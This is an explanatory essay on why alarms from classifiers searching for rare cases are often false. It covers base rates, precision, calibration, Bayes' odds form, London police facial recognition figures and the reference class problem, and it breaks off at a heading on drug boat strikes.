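# What a High Confidence Score Means When True Cases Are Extremely Rare

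## What a rare-event classifier reports and how its errors are counted

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that sorts cases into kinds. Banks use classifiers to pick out fraudulent payments, police forces to find wanted people in a crowd, hospitals to find early cancers on scans, and intelligence agencies to look for terrorists. In each of these uses, the true cases, meaning those that really are of the kind sought, make up a tiny part of what the classifier examines. The classifier usually attaches a number to each case it flags, and it is natural to read that number as the chance that the flag is right.

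A classifier screens one million people, of whom 100, or 1 in 10,000, are true cases. It raises an alarm about one person, and the operator's screen shows "95 per cent" beside the name. The figure might mean that the alarm has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but it might also be a percentage of something else, or not a percentage at all. The operator cannot tell which from the number alone.

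A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts fraud at between 0.014 and 0.016 per cent of card payments in each half-year from 2022 to 2024, or roughly 1.5 payments in 10,000. Measured by value rather than number of payments, the 2024 rate was higher, at 0.033 per cent.

### From features to alarms

A classifier uses features, which are measurable facts about a case, such as the amount of a payment, the country of the card, or the distance between two points on a face. The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight learned from past cases and add up the results. Neural networks repeat similar steps through many layers. Both produce a single number, the score. *Transaction risk prevention*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a model that uses hundreds of risk factors about each payment,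 along with data from other businesses on Stripe's network, to give the payment a score from 0 to 99.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a case raises an alarm. By default, Stripe treats payments that score 75 or above as high risk and blocks them, while those that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and go through. Worldline, another payments company, refuses transactions at 60 and sends the merchant a warning at 30, and merchants can change both settings. An alarm therefore reflects the operator's choice as well as the evidence about the case. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

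Some searches have no threshold. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a face search in a criminal investigation always returns a list of the most similar photographs, whether or not the person sought is in the database. The first photograph on the list is therefore only the most similar one in the database, and it may show someone else.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

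With a threshold in place, every case ends in one of four ways. A true case either raises an alarm (a true alarm) or does not (a miss). Any other case either raises an alarm (a false alarm) or does not (a correct pass). Suppose that the classifier in the example catches 90 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
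| True cases | 90 true alarms | 10 misses | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct passes | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of true cases in the population searched: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01 per cent. Doctors call it prevalence.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists also call recall, is the share of true cases that raise an alarm: 90 in 100, or 90 per cent.
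- The false positive rate is the share of other cases that raise an alarm all the same: 9,999 in 999,900, or 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true cases: 90 in 10,089, or about 0.9 per cent. In medicine its name is positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each come from a single row of the table. Precision comes from the left-hand column, which includes alarms from both rows, so it also depends on how many people are in each row. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation. Precision is the relevant rate for an operator who sees an alarm, because it is the share of alarms that are true cases. It is an average over all 10,089 alarms, though, and those with the highest scores may well be correct more often than the rest.

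Real deployments seldom provide every count in the table. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 fans at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those alarms were false. That gives a precision of 7 per cent and a false positive rate of about 1.4 per cent. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from these figures because it requires the number of persons of interest the software missed.

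Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, counting both true alarms and correct passes. The classifier in the table is right about 989,991 people in a million, or 99 per cent. A system that never raises an alarm is wrong about the 100 true cases and right about the other 999,900 people, so its accuracy is 99.99 per cent. It therefore scores higher than the classifier in the table, although it finds none of the true cases and the classifier finds 90.

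In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) describes J. P. Finley's 1884 report on an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. Finley's "percentages of verifications" exceeded 95 per cent, but the index counted every correct forecast of no tornado as a success, and critics objected in print within six months. In CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, correct "no" forecasts dominate the table of outcomes, and the improvement over random chance is 36 per cent. Finley's forecasts had some skill, but the 95 per cent figure was a very poor measure of it.

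### Five things that go by the name of confidence

The "95 per cent confidence" shown beside an alarm can mean an estimated probability, a similarity score, a rank or rating, a degree of certainty that an analyst or a language model has stated, or an accuracy figure for the whole system. Each is true under different conditions, and only some bear directly on whether that alarm is right.

A classifier's score can be an estimate of the probability that a particular case is true. Worldline, for example, defines a fraud score of 90 as a 90 per cent possibility that the transaction is fraudulent. Such a score can be checked only across a group of transactions, because each one is either fraudulent or not. Calibration is the agreement between scores and outcomes. In the standard illustration, given by Lane (2025) in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a classifier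 is perfectly calibrated on ten cases if it gives each a confidence of 0.7 and seven prove correct. Lane also warns that confidence scores do not always represent true probabilities. In the running example, the 95 per cent is accurate if about 95 of every 100 people who receive that score are true cases. Only 90 of the classifier's 10,089 alarms are true, so it could meet this condition only by giving a score of 95 to fewer than 100 of them.

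A score described as a probability may not be one, and Worldline's breakdown of orders allows a rough check. The company puts 90 per cent of orders at scores from 0.10 to 4.99, 5 per cent from 5 to 9.99, 3 per cent from 10 to 29.99, and 2 per cent at 30 or above. If the scores were true probabilities, about 1.2 per cent of orders would be fraudulent even if every order had the lowest score in its range, which is about 80 times the European fraud rate for card payments. The comparison is loose because Worldline scores orders in North America, including those it later refuses, while the European rate covers all card payments, most of them made in person. Still, a merchant whose orders follow that breakdown and whose fraud rate is far below 1 per cent has reason to doubt that a score of 90 means a 90 per cent chance of fraud.

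Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, which is a long list of numbers. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score, which measures how much the images resemble each other. The National Academies state that similarity scores "cannot be interpreted as likelihoods, probabilities, or a 'percentage match.'" Each developer uses its own scale. Many scales run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but others run from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what the values mean. A 95 from one product may not be equivalent to a 95 from another, and neither means a 95 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person.

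A similarity score can support a claim about how often strangers' faces would match that closely. Innovatrics, a maker of face-matching software, ties the score in one of its products to the false accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the software would wrongly accept. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 30 corresponds to about 1 wrong acceptance in 1,000, and a score of 50 to about 1 in 100,000. If that rate holds, someone who compares one wanted person's photograph with a million strangers should expect about ten of them to score 50 or more. The formula linking scores to rates is based on general data, so the rates may differ for a customer's own photographs. Innovatrics' *Matching explained*, which covers another of the company's products, states that its score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a percentage, though someone who sees only the screen would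 probably not realize this.

**A rank or a rating.** Stripe's scale of 0 to 99 looks much like Worldline's 0.01 to 100, but Stripe presents its score as a finer grading of risk levels and does not define it as a percentage. The score from the Israeli army's Lavender system, which rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100, is also a rating. A rating is sound if it orders cases correctly, so that payments scored 80 turn out to be fraudulent more often than payments scored 70. Even a perfect ordering does not show how often payments at either score are fraudulent.

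A case's percentile rank can be very different from its probability of being a true case. In *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, Romanosky and Jacobs discuss EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. A flaw with a 10 per cent chance sits at about the 88th percentile, because most flaws score lower. An engineer who mistook that percentile for a probability would overstate the danger almost ninefold. The error would be far larger in the running example. If "95" is a percentile, 50,000 of the million people rank at or above it. Even if all 100 true cases are among them, only 1 in 500 of them is a true case.

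**A stated degree of certainty** is a person's judgement, given in words or as a percentage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives US intelligence agencies a common vocabulary for this, in which "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. An analyst's "almost certain" judgements are sound if, over many of them, 95 to 99 per cent come true. The directive reserves "confidence" for the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely. The separation has worked less well in practice. Researchers at the US National Intelligence University found that the directive left confidence levels undefined and that analysts and agencies use the term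 inconsistently.

Language models also give percentages when a user asks how sure they are. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such an answer "is more text", because the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. The paper allows that outside correction on fresh data can improve the numbers.

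Measurements partly support this scepticism. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) report that models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. Overconfidence is greatest on hard tasks, and the models are underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, since superseded, and scored the confidence percentages the models stated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Five of the 15 scored worse than a respondent who guesses blindly among the four options and always states 25 per cent, although the best models did about as well as a human volunteer. These questions differ greatly from a search where 1 person in 10,000 is a true case, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

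Sometimes the 95 per cent is an accuracy figure for the whole system, measured in a test, and is therefore the same for every alarm, strong or weak. It is true if the classifier got that share of cases right under the test's conditions. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 return the correct entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. The photographs were mostly close to ideal, and the figure covers searches for people who are in the database. False matches come mainly from people who are not in it, such as an ordinary casino visitor whose face the software compares with a list of known card sharps. The 99.9 per cent does not measure how often such people are falsely matched.

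### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

An accuracy figure also needs a denominator, which sellers and journalists often leave out. Suppose a supplier describes the classifier in the running example as "90 per cent accurate".

If the supplier means sensitivity, the claim is correct for the classifier in the table, which finds 90 of the 100 true cases. But sensitivity does not depend on the number of false alarms. The table has 9,999 of them, and the claim would still be correct with ten times as many.

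If the supplier means precision, nine in ten alarms are correct. A classifier that raises 90 true alarms can then raise only 10 false ones among 999,900 people, so its false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000. The classifier in the table would have to cut its false alarms a thousandfold to reach that rate.

If the supplier means overall accuracy, the classifier is wrong about 100,000 of the million people. If it still misses 10 true cases, the other 99,990 errors are false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms is correct. A system that never raised an alarm would be almost ten percentage points more accurate.

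Two classifiers that find the same 90 people can both be called "90 per cent accurate", even if one's alarms are right nine times in ten and the other's less than once in a thousand. Precision is also not enough without sensitivity. A system that raised ten alarms in the whole million, nine of them right, would have 90 per cent precision but miss 91 of the 100 true cases.

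## Why most alarms are false when true cases are rare

Precision depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem shows how they combine, and its odds form is the easiest to use because it takes only one multiplication.

Odds compare two counts. If 100 people in a million are true cases, the odds that a person picked at random is one of them are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Now a classifier screens everybody. The number of true alarms is the number of true cases times the sensitivity, and the number of false alarms is the number of other people times the false positive rate. Dividing the one by the other gives:

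true alarms / false alarms = (true cases / other people) × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The left-hand side is the odds that an alarm is right. On the right, the first bracket holds the odds before the alarm, and the second holds the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alarm is for a true case than for anyone else. In short:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

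Suppose the classifier catches 99 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other people. Its likelihood ratio is 99. The odds that a person is a true case start at 1 to 9,999, and an alarm raises them to 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. Among a million people, there would be 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, a precision of just under 1 per cent. An alarm is still strong evidence, since it raises the chance that a person is a true case about a hundredfold, but that chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and so reaches only 1 in 102.

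The absence of an alarm is far more reliable than an alarm. Only one of the 989,902 people the classifier does not flag is a true case. Most of that reliability comes from the base rate, though, because even before screening, each person had a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of not being a true case.

The table gives the precision of a classifier with 99 per cent sensitivity at different base rates and false positive rates.

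| Base rate | False positive rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

Precision is about 50 per cent when the false positive rate equals the base rate. If true cases become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall tenfold to keep precision the same.

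Running the same multiplication backwards gives the strength of evidence needed to justify the "95 per cent" on the operator's screen. A 95 per cent chance is odds of 19 to 1. Raising the odds from 1 to 9,999 to that level takes a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9,999, or about 190,000. With 99 per cent sensitivity, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 192,000, or about five people in the whole million. With a 1 per cent false positive rate, it raises nearly two thousand times as many false alarms.

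### Why the false positive rate is the limit

In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen machines and users. The site generates a million log entries a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten entries. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

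Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be correct. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be correct, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that performance is limited by how well a detector suppresses false alarms, and that how well it recognises intrusions matters much less.

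Halving the sensitivity lowers the odds that an alarm is true exactly as much as doubling the false positive rate does. But sensitivity leaves less room for improvement, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Raising it from 70 to 100 per cent multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies them by a thousand. Very poor sensitivity still matters. If Axelsson's detector caught only a tenth of intrusions, its precision would fall from 67 to 17 per cent at the same false positive rate.

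Axelsson then compared the required rate with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. Some that learned or stored patterns of known attacks came close to the required rate, but Axelsson doubted that they would do as well on working networks. In the largest test, the organisers had probably varied the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless activity. A false positive rate measured that way is likely to be too low.

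### The argument in three premises

The case against trusting rare-event alarms is often put as though it followed from rarity alone. It needs more than that:

1. True cases are rare in the group that the classifier searches.
2. The false positive rate is well above the base rate.
3. Repeated or combined tests tend to make the same mistakes, so further testing leaves most of the false alarms standing.

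The first two premises imply that most alarms from a single test are false, but the third is needed to conclude that most are still false after a second check. All three premises are about a particular system in a particular place, and any of them may not hold.

A disease can have a low base rate in the population but a much higher one among the people doctors test for it. Scientific American gives the example of a patient who comes to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever. The disease is far more common among people with those symptoms. If 1 in 10 of them has it, a positive result from a test with a likelihood ratio of 99 is right 92 per cent of the time. A bank that examines only payments its staff already find odd, or a police force that searches only a suspect's associates, may also find that a larger share of its alarms are correct. People often disagree about which group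 a person belongs with, as the next section explains.

The base rate also depends on what is counted. Axelsson counted log entries, and conceded that his figures fit some intrusions less well than others. An intruder who takes over an employee's account may leave traces in far more than ten entries. If the software instead judges each user's whole day, and one of 24 users is an impostor, the base rate is about 1 in 24. The alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 would then be right about four times in five, assuming software can achieve that ratio on whole days of behaviour.

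At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, most alarms are false only if the classifier wrongly flags more than about 1 person in 10,000, which rarity alone doesn't guarantee. An operator can always cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but how many more true cases the classifier then misses depends on how far their scores overlap with other people's. If the scores barely overlap, a high threshold removes nearly all the false alarms and few of the true ones, but no threshold can separate the two groups if thousands of innocent people score as high as the typical true case.

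Suppose everyone flagged by the first test takes a second, equally good one. If the two tests err independently, a person wrongly flagged by the first has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged by the second, and the tests' likelihood ratios multiply. The second test would again flag about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms and 98 of the 99 true ones, raising precision from 1 to nearly 50 per cent. A third such test would leave 97 true alarms and one false one. Precision would then be about 99 per cent, higher than the 95 per cent on the screen.

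That result holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and often they are not. A man who looks like a wanted person will still look like him when he walks past the next camera. An aid worker whose travel and phone calls resemble a courier's will make similar journeys next month. If half of the people wrongly flagged by the first test are flagged by the second for the same reason, about 5,000 false alarms remain beside 98 true ones, and precision rises only to 2 per cent. If all of them are flagged again, the second test removes no false alarms. Two programs trained on the same past cases may well share mistakes too, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears. Axelsson listed as an open question whether a combination of security measures protects at least as well as each does alone.

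A second check helps most when it relies on a different kind of evidence. If a police officer stops a man after a face match, reading his identity card can clear him even though a second camera would flag him again, because the information on the card has little to do with the shape of his face.

When a single alarm is enough to start an investigation, repeated screening can lead to more innocent people being investigated. If each yearly screening independently flags 1 per cent of innocent people, nearly 10 per cent of them will have had at least one false alarm after ten years. If the errors recur in the same people, fewer people will be wrongly flagged, but it will happen to them year after year.

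### Face recognition on London's streets

The second premise does not hold for a system run by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). Officers park vans with cameras in busy streets, and live facial recognition software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm, which the police call an alert.

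The Met's most recent annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 203 deployments, more than three million faces scanned, 2,077 alarms and 962 arrests. Ten of the alarms were false, so precision was 99.5 per cent, even though the great majority of passers-by were not on the list.

Newer figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October, with totals of about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alarms and 1,500 arrests. The Met confirmed 17 alarms as false and lists about 50 others as true but unconfirmed. If all the unconfirmed alarms were false, precision would still be about 98 per cent.

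The odds form shows how this is possible. In the 2024–25 figures, about 1 face in 1,500 set off a true alarm, and about 1 in 300,000 set off a false one. If the software missed nobody, the odds before an alarm were about 1 to 1,500 and the likelihood ratio was about 300,000, so the odds that an alarm was right were about 200 to 1. Nobody knows how many people it missed, but the number doesn't change these final odds. Any misses would mean more true cases in the crowd and a lower likelihood ratio, and the two changes cancel.

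A likelihood ratio of 300,000 would also be enough for the running example. With 1 true case in 10,000, precision would be about 97 per cent, so the 95 on the screen would be about right for an average alarm. Precision would fall to 23 per cent if only 1 case in a million were true.

Very few errors can produce such a ratio. The Met's watchlists in 2026 held about 15,000 to 19,000 entries, and the software compares every face with all of them. Seventeen false alarms in 4.65 million faces is therefore roughly one false match in five billion comparisons.

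Earlier systems were much worse. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the Met's cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alarms, seven of them false, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The table lists that deployment alongside the 2017 Cardiff football final, the recent figures, and a trial by the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways. The trial's results come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

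| Operation | Faces scanned | Alarms | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | 170,000 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 1 in 74 | 7% |
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 | 12.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 99.5% |
| Met, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | about 1 in 270,000 | 99.4% |
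| London rail stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 0% |

About 1 face in 1,000 set off a true alarm in Cardiff, a slightly higher share than in London in 2024–25. Cardiff's low precision therefore came from its false positive rate, which was about 4,000 times London's, rather than from a lack of true cases, as expected from Axelsson's argument. The improvement extends beyond the Met. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* describes false alarms outnumbering true ones across British forces in every year from 2017 to 2020, and true alarms outnumbering false ones in every year since 2022.

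The rail trial's false positive rate was about as low as the Met's, as far as one error can show, but its precision was zero because it raised no true alarms. A low false positive rate limits false alarms but doesn't help the system find wanted people. If wanted people had set off alarms in the stations as often as they did on the Met's chosen streets, the cameras would have found more than 200. The counts don't show whether very few people on the transport police's list came past or the software failed to recognise them. The trial continued over the summer, and Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by late September it had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition.

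The police and their critics have also disagreed about which rate to publish. The Met divides false alarms by all faces seen, and Big Brother Watch objects that this makes the technology look much more accurate than it is. At Oxford Circus, seven false alarms were 0.08 per cent of the faces but 87.5 per cent of the alarms. The Met's figure approximates the false positive rate, which is a passer-by's chance of setting off a false alarm. Someone the police have just stopped needs to know the share of alarms that are false. For 2024–25 the two figures are 0.0003 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the disagreement matters much less than it did in 2020, though it would matter again wherever true cases were rarer.

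### Recognising a known person and predicting an unknown one

The Met's results do not carry over to a search for unidentified terrorists or future offenders. Face recognition compares someone with a photograph of a particular person. Faces differ greatly between people and change slowly, so a stranger can be extremely unlikely to match closely. An officer can also check a match within minutes, which lets the police count their errors and adjust the threshold.

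A system that looks for an unknown terrorist has to rely on behaviour, such as calls, journeys and contacts, because it has no photograph to compare. Ordinary people share most of that behaviour. If 1 innocent person in 1,000 behaves in the way that raises an alarm, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, even if every terrorist behaves that way. In the running example, precision could then be no higher than 9 per cent. Scientific American cites a rough estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier that mining phone records and similar data for terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. His figure depends on assumed rates, but his reasoning is sound because plots do not always have clear warning signs and hardly anyone is plotting.

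### A correct match is not proof of guilt

The Met's 99.5 per cent is the share of alarms in which the software correctly picked out someone on the watchlist. It does not measure whether that person had done anything wrong. Of the 2,077 alarms in 2024–25, 46 per cent led to an arrest. In the 2026 records, just over half of alarms led to an arrest and more than a third led to no action. In Tooting on 26 March 2026, the Met confirmed all 15 alarms as correct, made two arrests and took no action in 12 cases.

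A correct match does not always lead to an arrest, because the watchlist includes people whom the police may check but have no grounds to arrest, such as registered sex offenders living under court-imposed conditions. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 matches were presumably also correct, but those people were obeying the rules. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

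An arrest does not establish guilt either. By October 2025 the Met had used the technology to make more than 1,400 arrests, and had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those people. Precision depends on what counts as a true case. It is 99.5 per cent if a true case is a person on the list and 46 per cent if it is a person the police then arrest, and it would be different again if it were a person a court convicts.

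### Who bears the false alarms

The immediate consequences were small for the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25. The Met did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alarm.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten were from black ethnic backgrounds. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases can still be informative, depending on who walked past the cameras. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time if half the faces belonged to black people, but less than once in 10,000 times if a fifth did. The Met's deployment records give the number of faces but not their ethnicity, so they can't be used for this kind of test.

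An imbalance could arise even if the Met's claim about the software is right. Jacques reports that independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at thresholds of 0.6 and above, and the Met used 0.64 at every deployment in its 2026 record. But where the police park their vans also matters. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, a report that calls on the Met to stop using the technology, argues that deployments fall disproportionately in areas with more black, Asian and mixed-race residents. People in those areas pass the cameras more often, so they have more chances of triggering a false alarm even if the risk on each pass is the same for everyone. The make-up of the watchlist could have a similar effect. Software is most likely to confuse people who look alike, so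 a list with many black faces gives black passers-by more chances of a false match.

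## Which base rate applies to a particular case

Bayes' theorem requires a base rate but doesn't determine which group's rate to use. In the running example, the rate was 1 in 10,000 because 100 of the million people screened were true cases. But a person who triggers the alarm also belongs to many smaller groups, such as travellers on one route or people the police already suspect, and each group has its own share of true cases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007), it arises when we can classify the same thing in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

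Suppose the million people are travellers. Of these, 10,000 take a particular route, and 20 of them are true cases, so the base rate on that route is 1 in 500. The police also have files on 50 of the million, and 5 of those 50 are true cases. The classifier has a likelihood ratio of 99, which for the moment we can assume is the same in every group. It raises an alarm about a man who takes the route and has a police file:

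| Group | Base rate | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| All travellers | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Travellers on the route | 1 in 500 | 17% |
| People with a police file | 1 in 10 | 92% |

All three base rates are correct, and he belongs to all three groups. The "95 per cent" on the operator's screen would be about right if he belonged to a group in which 1 person in 6 was a true case.

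The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. A group defined by route, age, ticket price and luggage may contain only 40 people, too few for a reliable base rate. If it has no known true cases, that doesn't mean the risk is zero. A case can also belong to two narrow groups with different base rates. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) told 117 people that 80 per cent of the doctoral students in a school of social sciences were male and that 70 per cent of the students in its sociology department were female. They were asked for the chance that a doctoral student in sociology was male, and the most common answers were 30 and 80 per cent. Neither is wrong, because the two figures don't determine how many doctoral students in sociology are men.

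Many philosophers treated this as a difficulty only for frequentists, who define a probability as a share of some group. Hájek argued that it also affects the rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, whenever those accounts have enough content to guide a decision. He held that every probability is conditional on something, so "1 per cent, given that he is a traveller" and "17 per cent, given that he takes this route" are compatible. He conceded that this does not settle which one to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain a belief about an individual.

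The problem is easier to manage for an organisation that makes many predictions and learns how they turn out. If two models group customers differently and disagree about thousands of them, the outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and for which customers. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem in this setting, although they cannot solve it for one individual. This helps a bank that scores millions of payments, but not an agency that acts on a few dozen cases and never learns the truth about them.

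### Do population figures bear on an individual?

The best-known experiments on this question use a story about a taxi. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In that city, 85 per cent of cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a test shows that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds of a Green cab from 15:85 to 60:85, or a 41 per cent chance. When Bar-Hillel put the problem to 52 people, the median answer was 80 per cent, and only about a tenth came close to 41 per cent.

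Bar-Hillel called this the base-rate fallacy and traced it to judgements of relevance. People rank information by how relevant it seems, and a general statistic seems irrelevant next to testimony about the particular cab involved. The published version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), concludes that people combine a base rate with other evidence when the two seem equally relevant. One test replaced the cabs with two motors in a pumping station, one of which had caused 85 per cent of past breakdowns. The arithmetic was the same, but the base rate now described the condition of a particular machine, and the median answer was 40 per cent. The effect was uneven, with medians ranging from 38 to 75 per cent in four other stories of this kind.

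The Oxford philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in 1981 that people who answered 80 per cent had made no mistake. He held that a population figure bears on an individual only if it reflects some cause at work in that individual's case, and the number of Blue cabs in a city does not. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, where A is 19 times as common for demographic reasons. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates B, and the patient can safely take only one treatment. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 83 per cent for A. Cohen thought that a patient who cared about their own recovery, and not about a hospital's long-run success, would be irrational to choose the treatment for A.

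Of 2,000 people in this position, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test indicates B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. Each of these 460 people wants only to survive and has a better chance with the treatment for A, which suggests that Cohen's intuition is wrong. His intuition is more persuasive if A is common only in a region the patient has never visited, but the patient then still needs a base rate, just a different one.

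Cohen's argument is stronger for the cab problem. The 85 per cent describes all the cabs in the city, but the court needs the proportion on that street at that hour. If Green ran half the cabs there at night, 80 per cent would be the right answer. Bar-Hillel accepted that a known rate for one district can replace the city-wide rate, but added that the city-wide rate still counts if the local one is only an estimate. Bar-Hillel also noted that courts are usually reluctant to hear base rates, and thought that some of their objections were sound and others were examples of the fallacy.

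In a 1996 review of the experiments, Jonathan Koehler objected that few real decisions look like the textbook problem. An experimenter states one base rate and vouches for it, but outside the laboratory base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. Koehler also concluded that people take more account of base rates than talk of a fallacy implies, especially when they have learned them from experience.

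Koehler was right about the difference, but an uncertain base rate is a reason to work with a range, and even a wide range can be informative. If the rate in the running example might be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is right is between 0.1 and 9 per cent. The operator still knows that 95 per cent is far too high. Uncertainty is a much bigger problem when the base rate could be that of "all travellers" or that of "people with a police file", because the chance that an alarm is right then ranges from 1 to 92 per cent.

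### Counting the same evidence twice

The table of travellers uses a likelihood ratio of 99 for every group. The classifier's actual ratio often differs between groups, because the classifier may already have used the facts that define a narrow group.

Suppose the route is one of those features. The classifier then flags all 20 true cases on the route, but also 2,495 of the 9,980 other people on it. Across the whole million, it still catches 99 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. An operator sees an alarm, notices that the man takes the suspicious route, starts from 1 in 500, multiplies the odds by 99 and gets 17 per cent. But only 20 of the 2,515 alarms on that route are right, which is 0.8 per cent. The operator's answer is about 20 times too high because he counted the route twice, once in the base rate and once in the alarm.

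The operator can calculate the probability correctly in two ways. One is to start from the rate for all travellers and treat the route as part of the evidence behind the alarm, which gives about 1 per cent. The other is to start from the route's rate of 1 in 500 and use a likelihood ratio measured among people on the route. The classifier flags all of the true cases there and a quarter of the others, so that ratio is only 4, and the probability is 0.8 per cent.

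Police files can lead to the same mistake. If officers opened the 50 files because of the travel patterns that the classifier also looks for, the classifier will flag almost everyone with a file. If it flags all 5 true cases and 40 of the other 45, an alarm about a person with a file is right 11 per cent of the time rather than 92. The file and the alarm are not independent reasons for suspicion, because both come from the same journeys. As with repeated tests, likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among true cases and among everyone else. Bar-Hillel listed how to combine evidence that is not independent as a question for further research.

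### The strikes on suspected drug boats

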